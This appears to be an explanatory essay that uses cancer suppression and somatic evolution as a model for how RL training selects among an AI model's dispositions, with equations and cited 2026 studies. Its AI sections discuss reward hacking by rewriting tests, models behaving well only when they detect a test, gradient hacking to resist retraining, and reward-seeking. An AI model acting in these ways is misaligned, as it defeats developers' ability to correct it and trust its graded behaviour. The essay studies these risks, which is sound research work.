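# Cancer suppression in the body as a model for limiting selection among an AI system's dispositions

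## Selection among the cells of a body

Cancer is a disease in which cells multiply when they should not and invade parts of the body where they do not belong. It results from evolution inside a single body. Cells acquire mutations and pass them on when they divide, and lineages that grow faster crowd out the rest. Biologists call this somatic evolution. It happens in everyone, and large animals reach old age only because their bodies have several ways of keeping it slow.

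Training an artificial intelligence (AI) system also involves selection. It makes some of the system's behaviors more common and others rarer, depending on how well they score, and a behavior can score well without being what the developers wanted. A body needs its cells to keep dividing, and developers need training to keep changing the model, but both processes can also favor unwanted cells or behaviors. It is less clear whether the body's solutions would work for AI, and the answer may differ for each protection.

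### From one mutation to a clone

Natural selection requires variants that leave different numbers of descendants and pass on the traits responsible. Cells in a body meet these requirements. They copy DNA very reliably, but a body makes so many copies that errors accumulate. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a philosopher's account of what makes a population evolve, Godfrey-Smith (2009) points out that most copying errors in an animal like a human must occur outside the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, because the other cells are so much more numerous. A person starts as one fertilized egg with one genome and develops into many cell lineages whose genomes slowly diverge.

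Most mutations don't affect a cell's growth, and many of the others impair it. A few are driver mutations, which make a cell's lineage grow at the expense of its neighbors. The descendants of one cell, which share its mutations, form a clone. Even a small selective advantage can produce a large clone. In a healthy adult tissue, each stem cell (a long-lived cell that renews itself and supplies the tissue with specialized cells) leaves on average one stem cell behind per division, so the number of stem cells holds steady. Suppose a driver mutation raises that average to 1.05. If nothing intervenes, a clone that starts from one stem cell will have about 130 after a hundred rounds of division and about 17,000 after two hundred.

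Chronic granulocytic leukemia, now usually called chronic myeloid leukemia, follows this sequence. It begins in the bone marrow, when two chromosomes in one blood-forming stem cell exchange pieces. This produces a shortened chromosome, called the Philadelphia chromosome, which is found in 85 to 90 percent of typical cases. Nowell (1976), in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations*, thought it reasonable to guess that this rearrangement disturbs the control of cell division and so starts the leukemia. Later work confirmed this by showing that the exchange fuses two genes into one, whose protein keeps prompting the cell to divide. The stem cell's descendants inherit the fused gene. For several years the clone expands and the patient is only mildly ill. Then a cell within the clone acquires a further change, often a second Philadelphia chromosome or an extra chromosome 8. Its descendants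 outgrow the rest of the clone, and the disease enters an accelerated phase, which in 1976 was the final one.

A clone can also spread by chance. The lining of the intestine renews itself from tiny pits called crypts, and Frank (2007), in *Dynamics of Cancer*, cites an estimate of four to six active stem cells per crypt in a mouse's small intestine. In some tissues, chance may decide whether none, one or both of a stem cell's daughters remain stem cells. If so, in a pool this small, one lineage will eventually die out and another will take its place, even if the two are equally fit. This random change is called drift, and a variant reaches fixation when it has replaced all the others. With five equally fit stem cells, each has a one in five chance that its descendants will eventually fill the pool.

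How much chance matters depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. It can be far smaller than the actual number of cells. A mouse crypt has a couple of hundred cells, but nearly all of them will die within about a week without lasting descendants, so its effective population size is closer to five. In a population that small, a mutant with a real advantage often dies out anyway, and a mutant with a disadvantage sometimes takes over. In a very large population, a slight advantage affects the outcome far more reliably once the mutant has survived its first few divisions.

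### What a body does about it

Nowell, a pathologist, proposed that most tumors develop as the leukemia does. One cell partly escapes normal growth control and multiplies. Its descendants are genetically unstable and keep producing variants, nearly all of which die because their metabolism is worse or because the immune system destroys them. Occasionally a variant grows faster than the tumor around it, and its descendants become the next dominant population. Good evidence supported the idea of a single founding cell. Each cell in a woman's body has only one active X chromosome, and which one is active varies from cell to cell. In women whose two X chromosomes code for distinguishable versions of a certain enzyme, researchers found that a tumor typically makes just one version throughout, as expected if it all came from one cell. Nowell admitted exceptions, such as some tumors caused by viruses,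 and left open how much of the later change was genetic in the strict sense.

The theory implied that tumors can adapt to treatment. A drug kills the cells sensitive to it and leaves the resistant ones more room to grow, so the tumor adapts through the same process of variation and selection that built it. This adaptation should interest anyone who hopes to correct an AI system by repeated retraining more than any other feature of cancer.

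A year earlier, the biologist John Cairns had asked why fitter cells so rarely take over a tissue if they are able to. The lining of the human colon replaces itself at least weekly, or 3,000 times or more by the age of sixty by Frank's estimate, and about nine in ten human cancers arise in such surface layers. Yet most people never develop colon cancer. In a passage that Frank quotes, Cairns reasoned that animals with constantly dividing tissues should have evolved ways to produce fewer variant cells and to keep cells from competing freely with one another. These protections should be most highly developed in the surface layers, where most cell division takes place.

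Godfrey-Smith generalizes this idea by treating populations as more or less Darwinian. A population's capacity for significant evolution depends on several factors that vary by degree, including how faithfully traits are inherited, how much variation there is, and how far differences in reproduction come from the individuals' own characteristics rather than their circumstances. When single cells joined into many-celled organisms, the cells lost much of their capacity to evolve independently, a loss Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinizing". *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations* (Germain, 2012) describes the two main ways this happened. Cells came to depend on one another for food and defense, so none can benefit for long from acting independently. Also, only the germ line leads to the next generation, so a skin cell's lineage ends with the body however well the cell does. In *Darwinian Populations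 and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews that shares the title of Godfrey-Smith's book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett adds that a germ cell's prospects differ from a skin cell's because of its location, not its own merit. On this view, cancer is the reversal of de-Darwinizing.

Germain thinks evolutionary accounts of cancer overstate the role of selection. Selection certainly occurs in tumors, since some cell lineages thrive while others go extinct, but this doesn't show that selection built the tumor's abilities step by step. Many of those abilities were already present in healthy cells. Normal stem cells, for instance, renew themselves indefinitely, and a mutation need only release such a capacity or misplace it. Suppression is still needed, because a single released capacity can kill. Since selection doesn't have to build these abilities from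 scratch, a short period of it may be enough to do serious damage.

Nowell observed that the speed of a tumor's progression depends on how often mutants arise and how strongly their surroundings favor them. Adding the means by which bodies remove cells and confine them gives four things that a protection can reduce:

- The supply of variants. Cells repair damaged DNA, so fewer mutations pass to their daughters.
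- The advantage a variant has. If signals from the surrounding tissue hold a mutant to the normal rate of growth, the mutation gains it nothing.
- The persistence of a variant. A damaged cell may dismantle itself, a process called apoptosis or programmed cell death, or the immune system may kill it.
- The size and duration of the competition. A clone shut inside one crypt has only a handful of rivals to displace, and a lineage that can divide only a few times has little opportunity to evolve.

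Tumor suppressor genes are genes whose normal products restrain growth, repair damage or trigger cell death.

The four also affect one another, because most cancers need several driver mutations in the same lineage. If a particular second mutation occurs in one cell in a million each year, a single cell that already carries the first mutation would take a million years to acquire it, on average, but it would appear in a clone of a million such cells in about one year. A barrier that only keeps the first clone small therefore makes the second step far less likely, and Frank credits the compartments of the intestine and skin with this effect.

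### Dispositions under training

A large language model is a computer program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent calculates how a small change in every parameter would have reduced the error, or loss, and makes that change. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each complete attempt, called a rollout, a score called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the steps in high-scoring rollouts become more likely.

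A disposition is a tendency of the trained model to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. For example, a model that earns reward whenever its code passes a set of tests might, in one rollout out of a hundred, rewrite the tests instead of fixing the code. That rollout earns full reward, so the next update makes rewriting tests slightly more likely, which leads to more such rollouts and more reward for them. After enough updates, the disposition may be common. This process can be called within-learner selection: training makes some dispositions in one model more common than others because of their effects on reward or loss. Like somatic evolution, it can be described with equations.

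*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the same logic to predict that an AI will have whatever patterns of thought lead to behavior that gets those patterns selected. This rule is less informative than it sounds, because very different motivations fit it. A model that pursues reward for its own sake could score very well, and so could one with a collection of habits tied to particular situations, or one with almost any long-term goal that it serves by scoring well for now. A sequel, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can act in radically different ways once in use. It also concedes that the rule leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations, a process that has no counterpart in a tissue.

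Germain's point about cancer applies fairly well to language models. A model has a large repertoire after its first stage of training, because the text it learned from describes nearly everything people do, including cheating and deceit. Reinforcement learning may therefore only need to make an existing unwanted disposition more frequent, rather than create one from nothing.

Once developers notice a model rewriting tests, they can penalize it, and training will usually make the behavior rarer. A disposition that correction fails to reach is more worrying. Suppose a model behaves well wherever it finds signs of a test and badly elsewhere. The rollouts that developers grade then contain nothing to penalize, and the disposition survives every round. *From personas to intentions* warns more generally that training may improve a model's results on alignment evaluations while leaving the underlying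 motivations unchanged. A cancer is so dangerous because it no longer responds to the signals that would halt or kill a normal cell, so a disposition that escapes correction resembles a cancerous clone more closely than one that is merely common. Penalizing only visible misbehavior lets the hidden kind persist, much as drug treatment leaves resistant cells behind.

None of this requires a disposition to have purposes of its own. In the exchange with Dennett and colleagues, Godfrey-Smith objects to treating evolution as a contest between agents with agendas. Dennett quotes the book's plainer alternative, which is to suppose that a certain mutation appeared in a certain population and ask what would happen to it. The same question applies equally well to a disposition in a training run.

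### Who has drawn the comparison

Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, comes closest to making the comparison with cancer. Elmore writes about gradient hacking, the possibility that all or part of a model influences how training changes it. In one version, training produces a subsystem with its own goal, which recognizes that further training might alter that goal and adjusts its performance to prevent this. Elmore thinks the nearest thing in biology is a selfish cell lineage such as cancer, which resists programmed cell death and evades the immune system. In the other version, a circuit persists because disturbing it would make the model perform worse. Elmore compares this to meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than the usual half of an animal's eggs or sperm. Elmore labels these ideas speculations, and they are best read as suggestions about where to look. The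 most obvious objection is that a tissue consists of separate cells that reproduce, whereas a model's dispositions all share one set of parameters.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued more broadly that alignment research should study problems evolution has solved. Miller mentions defenses against cancer only in passing, and his main example is the relation between an animal's genes and its brain. Genes are slow and blind, yet they build brains that mostly serve the genes' replication, and Miller compares their position to that of humans facing a much more intelligent AI. The lesson is partly discouraging, since evolution reached this result through an immense number of fatal failures.

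*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws an analogy to the immune system, while granting that such analogies have limits. In one of its examples, the thymus screens T cells, a class of immune cell, by exposing them to a wide range of the body's own molecules and eliminating the cells that bind too strongly. The surviving cells face further checks after they enter circulation. In the terms of the list above, these checks reduce the persistence of faulty variants. The cells being checked are themselves part of the body's defenses.

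A separate, popular comparison likens a superintelligent AI in human society to a cancer in a body. On this view, the AI would ignore the limits its neighbors accept, consume what they need and destroy the cooperation that sustained it. The whole AI system is the rogue cell, and the protections would have to be social, such as laws and institutions. In the comparison with within-learner selection, the model is the body, its dispositions are the clones, and the protections are choices about training. Either claim could be true without the other. A model with no stubborn dispositions might still upend a society by doing exactly what its owner asked, and a small model that could not threaten anyone might have a disposition that no amount of retraining removes.

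## How training selects among a model's dispositions

A pathologist can measure a clone by counting its cells, and the equivalent measure for a disposition is its prevalence. If a model rewrites the tests in 3 out of every 100 rollouts on a coding task, the prevalence of test-rewriting on that task is 3 percent. Training changes these percentages, and if it changes them according to how each disposition affects the reward, an unwanted disposition can spread for the same formal reason that a mutant clone does. Whether a model contains anything to suppress in the way a body suppresses clones therefore depends on how well the mathematics of selection describes training. Several groups tested this in 2026, and the mathematics held up fairly well, although a rare disposition is in a different position from a rare mutant.

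### The replicator equation

The replicator equation describes the simplest kind of selection, in which variants copy themselves exactly and differ only in how fast they grow:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here pᵢ is variant i's share of the population, fᵢ is its growth rate, f̄ is the population's average growth rate, and dpᵢ/dt is the rate at which the variant's share changes. A variant's share increases only if the variant grows faster than average. As the variant takes over, the average rises toward the variant's growth rate, and its share levels off.

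With only two variants, log-odds make the equation easier to follow. The odds of a variant with share p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds, L, are the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is −4.6 at 1 percent, 0 at 50 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent. L changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two growth rates, however rare the variant is. With the driver mutation from the earlier example, which raises a stem cell's average to 1.05, the mutants' odds grow by 5 percent each round. If one stem cell in a hundred carries the mutation, the mutants equal the normal cells in number after about 94 rounds. Starting ten times rarer, at one in a thousand, lengthens this by only about half, to 142 rounds.

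### Where training departs from it

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of a sampled rollout in proportion to its advantage, or how far its reward exceeds the expected reward for that task. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts pass and score 1 while six fail and score 0, each pass has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

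Like the replicator equation, training favors behaviors that do better than average. But training can't reinforce a behavior until it occurs in a rollout, whereas a mutant cell divides at its own rate however few cells resemble it. In a toy model, each possible behavior has one adjustable number, a logit, and a higher logit makes the behavior more probable. Each time a behavior occurs, training moves its logit in proportion to its advantage. A behavior that occurs in 1 percent of rollouts is updated in only 1 percent of them, so on average its logit moves in proportion to its advantage times its prevalence. Under the replicator equation, the logit would move in proportion to the advantage alone.

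Another procedure, the natural gradient, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. This compensates for rare behaviors having fewer opportunities, and in the toy model it follows the replicator equation exactly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by Raab and colleagues that connects the natural gradient to the replicator equation. Most language-model training uses ordinary gradients, so rarity matters more in that training than in a tissue.

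A real model also has no separate logit for each behavior. An update that makes one rollout more likely changes the probability of many others, including rollouts on tasks outside the batch. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), an analysis of why models trained in this way can collapse onto a few strategies, includes this effect in its equation for how a rollout's probability changes. The change is the rollout's current probability times the learning rate times a growth rate, plus two terms for the random selection of tasks and rollouts in each batch. The growth rate is the sum of all the rollouts' advantages, each weighted by how strongly an update on that rollout carries over to this one. The result looks like the replicator equation with randomness added, except that a behavior's growth rate now depends on the advantages of related behaviors as well as its own. Cells in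 a tissue also affect one another, but they don't share a single genome that changes for all of them at once.

### Forecasting which behaviors will spread

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this kind of equation to practical use. Beam is a language model with about 500 billion parameters, which the company released for anyone to download. Before reinforcement learning came supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The engineers found that the checkpoint at the end of SFT already gave a fair idea of the model's later behavior, but that reinforcement learning could change the prevalence of a behavior dramatically. To predict which behaviors would change, they borrowed from population genetics:

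dL/dt ≈ 2κη·g·π(1−π)

- π is the prevalence of the behavior, the fraction of rollouts that show it.
- L is its log-odds, and t is training time.
- g is its selective advantage under the reward. If rollouts with the behavior score on average half a within-group standard deviation higher than rollouts without it, g is 0.5.
- κη is a single constant for how fast a given training recipe learns.

The factor π(1−π) comes from how GRPO computes advantages. Rollouts with the behavior score (1−π)g above the group average and make up a fraction π of the group, so together they push the behavior up by κη·π(1−π)g per batch. The remaining rollouts score πg below the average and make up a fraction 1−π, so they push the alternatives down by the same amount. Log-odds measure the gap between the behavior and the alternatives, so the two changes add, giving the factor of 2.

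At 50 percent prevalence, π(1−π) is 0.25, and at 1 percent it is 0.0099. So with the same g, the log-odds of the rarer behavior change about 25 times more slowly, while in the plain replicator equation the log-odds of both behaviors would change at the same rate. The delay accumulates over a training run. The table gives the time a favored behavior needs to reach 50 percent prevalence, as a multiple of the time it needs when it starts at 10 percent.

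| Starting prevalence | Replicator equation | Beam equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 76 |

Reflection AI ran into this problem with a behavior it wanted, which was for Beam to decline factual questions when it didn't know the answer. The early model hardly ever declined, so reinforcement learning had almost no refusals to reward. The engineers therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples in which about two-thirds of the responses were refusals to guess.

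Rarity protects unwanted behaviors as well. If developers penalize a behavior with constant strength, then by the Beam equation, reducing its frequency from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes more than eight times as long as reducing it from 50 percent to 1 percent, because the penalty can only act on rollouts in which the behavior occurs. A model's last unwanted behaviors may therefore survive merely because they are rare, whereas the last cells of a treated tumor often survive because the drug doesn't harm them.

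The company tested two predictions. One was that reward, by the same reasoning, should rise at a speed of κη·σ, where σ is the within-group standard deviation of the reward. Reward therefore rises only while rollouts on the same task differ in quality. The engineers fitted κη on one completed run and applied it to 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains correlated at r = 0.79. Predictions based only on the ceiling, the share of tasks the model could solve at least once in several attempts before training, correlated with actual gains at r = 0.46. The equation accounts for about 62 percent of the variation in gains (r²), and the ceiling for about 21 percent.

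The other prediction, which matters more for unwanted dispositions, was whether a given misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The behavior equation predicted this using the same κη, with π and g measured on a few dozen groups of scored rollouts before training. The engineers used these predictions to design filters and reward changes to reduce habits such as forcing answers into templates and adding needless formatting, and the habits declined as predicted.

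This is the best evidence so far that selection in the biological sense occurs in full-scale training, but the two results aren't equally strong, because Reflection AI gives no accuracy figure for the behavior forecasts comparable to the 0.79. All the runs come from one company. The equation also treats a habit's advantage, g, as fixed, although it can change as the model improves. For example, guessing helps less once the model knows most of the answers. The forecasts also cover only habits that a grader can spot.

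*Steepest Paths First* (2026) provides independent support from a study of response length. Breeders have long used an equation by the biologist Russell Lande, in which the change in a population's average traits depends on how strongly selection favors each trait and on how the traits vary together in inheritance. The paper derives a counterpart for policy-gradient training. It compares two directions in the space of a model's parameters, the one that would most increase reward and the one that would most increase length. If the two roughly agree, training for reward should also make responses longer. Calculated on the model before any reinforcement learning, the relation correctly predicted whether responses would at first get longer or shorter in all three settings tested. It also explained why a different prompt and length budget could reverse the trend. Three correct predictions would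 occur by chance one time in eight, so the result is no more than encouraging.

### Traits that spread without being the target

Training can greatly change the length of a model's responses even though nobody asked for it. Selection in biology has similar side effects. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. In a tumor, every mutation that the founding cell happened to carry spreads along with the driver mutation. Cancer biologists call these other mutations passengers, and most of them give the clone no advantage.

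Soubki and colleagues call the same effect in language models trait hitchhiking: training makes a trait more or less common although the reward doesn't target it. They describe it with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for changes in gene frequency:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

T is the average level of the trait, s is a score for how strongly a particular response shows it, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive when the responses that gained probability tend to be the ones that show the trait. The remaining term, an average, covers changes in a response's own trait score. This term is zero for a visible property of the text, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it.

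To isolate the effect, the researchers built an artificial learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and could also carry a trait that did not affect reward. GRPO made the trait spread when it was more common among high-quality actions and decline when it was more common among low-quality ones. A trait that no action carried could not spread, however well it would have correlated with reward.

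They then trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in the control runs, each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. After training, the researchers posed 512 new questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, to test whether the model's answers changed with them. When the suggestions in training had been right 75 or 90 percent of the time, two out of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 50 percent, one run in three did. In the 10 percent, 25 percent and control runs, the suggestions had almost no effect. The control models answered 99 percent of the questions correctly, so the task was easy enough to learn.

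This trait can fairly be called untargeted, but it was rewarded. The reward formula never mentions the user's suggestions, yet if they are right nine times in ten, copying them earns the reward nine times in ten. Floppy ears in Belyaev's foxes were different, because he never chose a fox for breeding on account of its ears. Among runs of the same kind, some models learned to copy the suggestions and others learned to do the sums, and only chance accounted for the difference.

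In a third experiment, the researchers trained a two-billion-parameter model on word problems and tracked 15 of its internal features over 20 updates. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Features associated with high reward before training generally became more active, those associated with low reward generally became less active, and neutral ones mostly stayed the same. Most of the change happened within about five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

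The changes calculated from the Price equation closely matched the measured ones throughout, with a correlation of 0.98 for the internal features. The equation is an algebraic identity that holds for any change in any population, so the close match mainly shows that the sampling was good. The calculation also requires the probabilities from after the update, and Soubki and colleagues accept that the equation can account for past changes but can't forecast future ones. A correlation measured before training was more useful, because it indicated the direction of change. A developer can therefore write a flawless grader and still spread an unwanted trait, if the trait is more common among the responses that deserve to be rewarded.

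### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for explaining why a trait spreads during training. It quantifies the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about whether reinforcement learning produces misaligned models have mostly been qualitative, and the framework is meant to give both sides something to measure. Its developers tested it on several training pipelines and models. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

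A reward-seeking AI works out what will score well and does it, unlike an AI whose habits happen to score well. The idea that training might favor reward-seeking comes from the behavioral selection model. This model includes a rule about which patterns of thought get selected and a prior, which is how likely each pattern was to begin with. In this model, a "motivation" is only a convenient description of how the AI's outputs depend on its inputs, and does not imply that anything inside the AI resembles a wish.

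The prior matters because very different motivations can score equally well. If reward-seeking and a sincere interest in helpful code lead to the same rollouts throughout training, g in the Beam equation is zero and the balance between them stays where the prior set it. The account is least complete here, because priors over motivations are very hard to measure when the motivations produce the same behavior. The prevalence of a visible trait, such as the use of bullet points, is easy to measure by comparison.

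*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to show how variety in training environments could favor reward-seeking. In the model, patterns of reasoning about reward compete with behaviors that score well without such reasoning. Reward-seeking is less likely to win if it is less likely at the start, but enough additional variety in the environments compensates. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking winning and losing is nearly a straight line.

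A rough calculation with the Beam equation gives a line of this kind. Suppose training draws equally on 100 environments, and in each one a local habit competes with reward-seeking. Each batch comes from one environment and reinforces both reward-seeking and that environment's habit, so reward-seeking gets 100 times as many updates as any single habit. At low prevalence, the effect of an update is proportional to the disposition's prevalence. Reward-seeking can therefore start out 100 times rarer than the habits and still keep pace, or 1,000 times rarer with 1,000 environments. Because a tenfold increase in the number of environments always offsets a tenfold decrease in starting prevalence, the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales.

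All of this assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over to the rest. A commenter on *Physics of RL* singles out this assumption, which could easily fail. For example, a model might learn to study the grader in coding tasks but never do so in conversation. The commenter also credits the toy model with a new idea, learnability. A motivation may win because the model improves faster at serving it than at serving its rivals, even if it scores no better at first. Explicit thought about reward might lead a model to try more strategies and to apply what it learns to other tasks. However, the toy model takes its list of competing patterns as given, while a real model might start with almost no reward-seeking, or with several versions of it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that a model can serve without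 roundabout reasoning, and that other goals closely tied to being selected are plausible for the same reasons.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, illustrates a rich-get-richer effect in reinforcement learning, as the factor π in the Beam equation would suggest at low prevalence. Another post, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, argues that a reward can only evaluate motivations that the model tries out. Both posts imply that developers have some control over the outcome before the first reward. A body has no comparable opportunity, because it can't choose which mutations its stem cells get.

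### What makes a disposition cancer-like

A disposition is cancer-like if training favors it even though it harms what the designers want. Training favors a disposition when selection raises its prevalence, either because the disposition earns reward itself or because it tends to accompany something that does. An odd turn of phrase that training doesn't affect is not cancer-like, and neither is a skill that spreads because it is useful. Whether a disposition is cancer-like also depends on the reward in use. For example, a habit of copying suggestions is cancer-like when the suggestions are usually right, but dies out when they are usually wrong.

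There is good evidence for cancer-like dispositions in this broad sense. The models that learned to follow wrong suggestions had one, and so did Beam under any reward function that amplified its needless formatting. In a more serious example, cited by Soubki and colleagues, models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward went on to misbehave more broadly (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). But most of these dispositions resemble benign growths. The bad habits shrank when Reflection AI changed the reward.

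The narrower and more dangerous kind of disposition also lowers its own chance of revision. In the Beam equation, the pressure to correct a disposition depends on g and on its prevalence in graded rollouts, so a disposition could escape correction by lowering either. It might appear only in ungraded settings, which keeps its prevalence in training near zero. Or it might produce the same rollouts as a good disposition whenever there is a grader, which makes g zero and leaves its prevalence unchanged. Any rare disposition gets some protection by accident, as the arithmetic above showed, but the narrower kind is protected by its own behavior. Training may still correct it, because the model's behaviors share parameters and an update on graded rollouts may change the ungraded ones too.

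There is much less evidence for this narrower kind. Neither the Beam runs nor the experiment with suggestions produced a clear case, and the researchers didn't try to train the suggestion-following models out of their habit. Reward-seeking is a plausible candidate. If developers penalize a reward-seeking model for rewriting tests, it has a reason to stop, and rewarding its better behavior then reinforces the motivation that caused the problem. It is unclear how often training produces such models. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported signs that reward-seeking grew over one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce this effect in the open model Olmo 3.

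## Slow-dividing stem cells and slow-changing parameters

The human small intestine sheds about 10 billion cells a day, and any mutations in those cells leave the body with them. Replacing the cells takes many divisions, which can introduce new mutations for somatic evolution to act on. The body limits this danger by spreading the divisions unevenly among cells. A few stem cells divide rarely. Their daughters, called progenitors, divide often but only a limited number of times. Each division brings them closer to becoming mature cells, which do the tissue's work, can't divide, and soon die or fall off. Biologists call this arrangement a differentiation hierarchy.

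A tissue could renew itself without stem cells if its finished cells copied themselves. In *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution*, Pepper, Sprouffske and Maley (2007) ask why the body instead makes finished cells from stem cells by way of progenitors, which requires more genetic machinery and extra cells that the body has to feed. They propose that this route suppresses somatic evolution, which needs a population that both renews itself and divides a lot. Stem cells renew themselves but divide little, and progenitors divide a lot but don't renew themselves.

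Developers can similarly let some of a model's parameters change quickly while others change slowly or stay fixed. They usually do this to save computation or prevent forgetting, so it doesn't follow that it also restrains unwanted dispositions.

### The conveyor belt

Nowak, Michor and Iwasa described the simplest hierarchy in *The linear process of somatic evolution* (2003). Cells stand in a line with the stem cell at one end. When a cell divides, one daughter keeps its place and the other takes the next place outward, which pushes every cell beyond it along by one and the last cell off the end. Even if a mutant in the middle of the line divides twice as fast as its neighbors, the cells behind it keep dividing and eventually push its whole clone off the end. Only the stem cell has no cells behind it, so only a mutation there can take over the line. *Patterns of Proliferative Activity in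 the Colonic Crypt Determine Crypt Stability* applies the process to a column of cells in the colon and gets the same result, provided no cells die early.

The line protects the tissue by making a mutant's growth rate irrelevant to whether it takes over. In a mixed population of N cells, where any cell's daughter can replace any other cell, a mutant that divides r times as fast as the rest takes over with probability (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/rᴺ). For ten cells and a mutant that divides twice as fast, this probability is about 50 percent. In a line of ten cells, a mutation in a random cell has a 10 percent chance of taking over, because it does so only if that cell is the stem cell.

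*Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?* (Hindersin, Werner and colleagues, 2016) points out that this indifference also has a drawback. A mutant that divides half as fast as its neighbors has about a 0.1 percent chance of taking over the mixed population, but a 10 percent chance in the line. By the paper's approximation, a structure that ignores fitness slows the total accumulation of mutations only if more than one mutation in N is advantageous. Most mutations are harmful or nearly neutral, so a short line may collect more mutations overall, even though it holds back those that speed up growth. Harmful mutations can make a tissue fail, and some may become dangerous in combination with later ones. A line with a single stem cell also dies out if that cell is lost, which may be why a crypt has several.

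Pepper and colleagues simulated a fuller version, with a pool of stem cells, several stages of progenitors, and feedback that adjusted cell division to keep the tissue at a steady size. They introduced single mutants that divided faster or died less often. In a tissue where all cells copied themselves, mutants that divided even moderately faster often took over. In the hierarchical tissue, mutants sometimes took over if they arose in a stem cell, but never if they arose in a progenitor, however large their advantage.

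In another experiment, mutations arose at random and the researchers recorded how long the average division rate took to double. Each extra stage halved the risk that the rate would double. If the body needs a fixed number of finished cells and each stage doubles the number of cells, an added stage halves the number of stem cells required. The shortest hierarchy, with only stem cells and finished cells, did worse than no hierarchy because the stem cells had to divide for both groups. Suppression worked best with more than four stages after the stem cells.

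The protection fails if cells can avoid differentiating. Letting progenitors renew themselves raised the risk of doubling by 86 percent. The researchers then added mutations that blocked differentiation, at a rate of one in 10,000 per daughter cell. Most of the blocked clones died out by chance, but the survivors grew exponentially, even though the mutation didn't directly affect how fast they divided. A blocked clone makes no fully differentiated cells, so the tissue runs short of them. The shortage stimulates all the dividing cells, including the mutants, and the growth of the mutant clone makes the shortage worse.

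Some real cancers fit this pattern, including the many blood cancers that involve blocked differentiation and colon tumors that begin with damage to *APC*, a gene that helps intestinal cells differentiate. *A Missing Hallmark of Cancer* (2022) argues that disrupted differentiation is probably among the most universal early steps toward a tumor. It can also give a stem cell an advantage, since one that produces only more stem cells will outgrow neighbors that use half their divisions to make progenitors.

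### Counting divisions

A hierarchy also reduces the number of mutations that arise. Derényi and Szöllősi (2017) calculated the size of this reduction in *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism to limit the accumulation of somatic mutations*. They counted the divisions along the longest line of descent, from the original stem cell to the last finished cell the tissue makes in a lifetime. Each division can introduce copying errors, so this number, the divisional load, should be roughly proportional to the number of mutations that last cell carries.

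Suppose each stem cell must give rise to N finished cells over a lifetime. The stem cells are level 0, the finished cells are level n, and the levels between them are progenitors. Each progenitor level puts out γ times as many cells as it receives from the level before. If γ is the same at every level, the divisional load is

D = N/γⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)(γ − 1) + 1

The first term is the number of times the stem cell divides. The second is the number of divisions the progenitor levels add, and the 1 is the division that produces the finished cell. Raising γ means the stem cell divides fewer times but makes the progenitor lineages longer. The best compromise for a given n is γ = N^(1/n), although γ can't fall below 2, because a cell that divides once and sends both daughters onward already doubles the output.

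For N of one million, the lowest possible loads are as follows.

| Levels after the stem cell (n) | Best γ | Divisions along the longest lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no progenitors | 1,000,001 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 299 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 76 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 32 |
| 20 | 2 | 22 |

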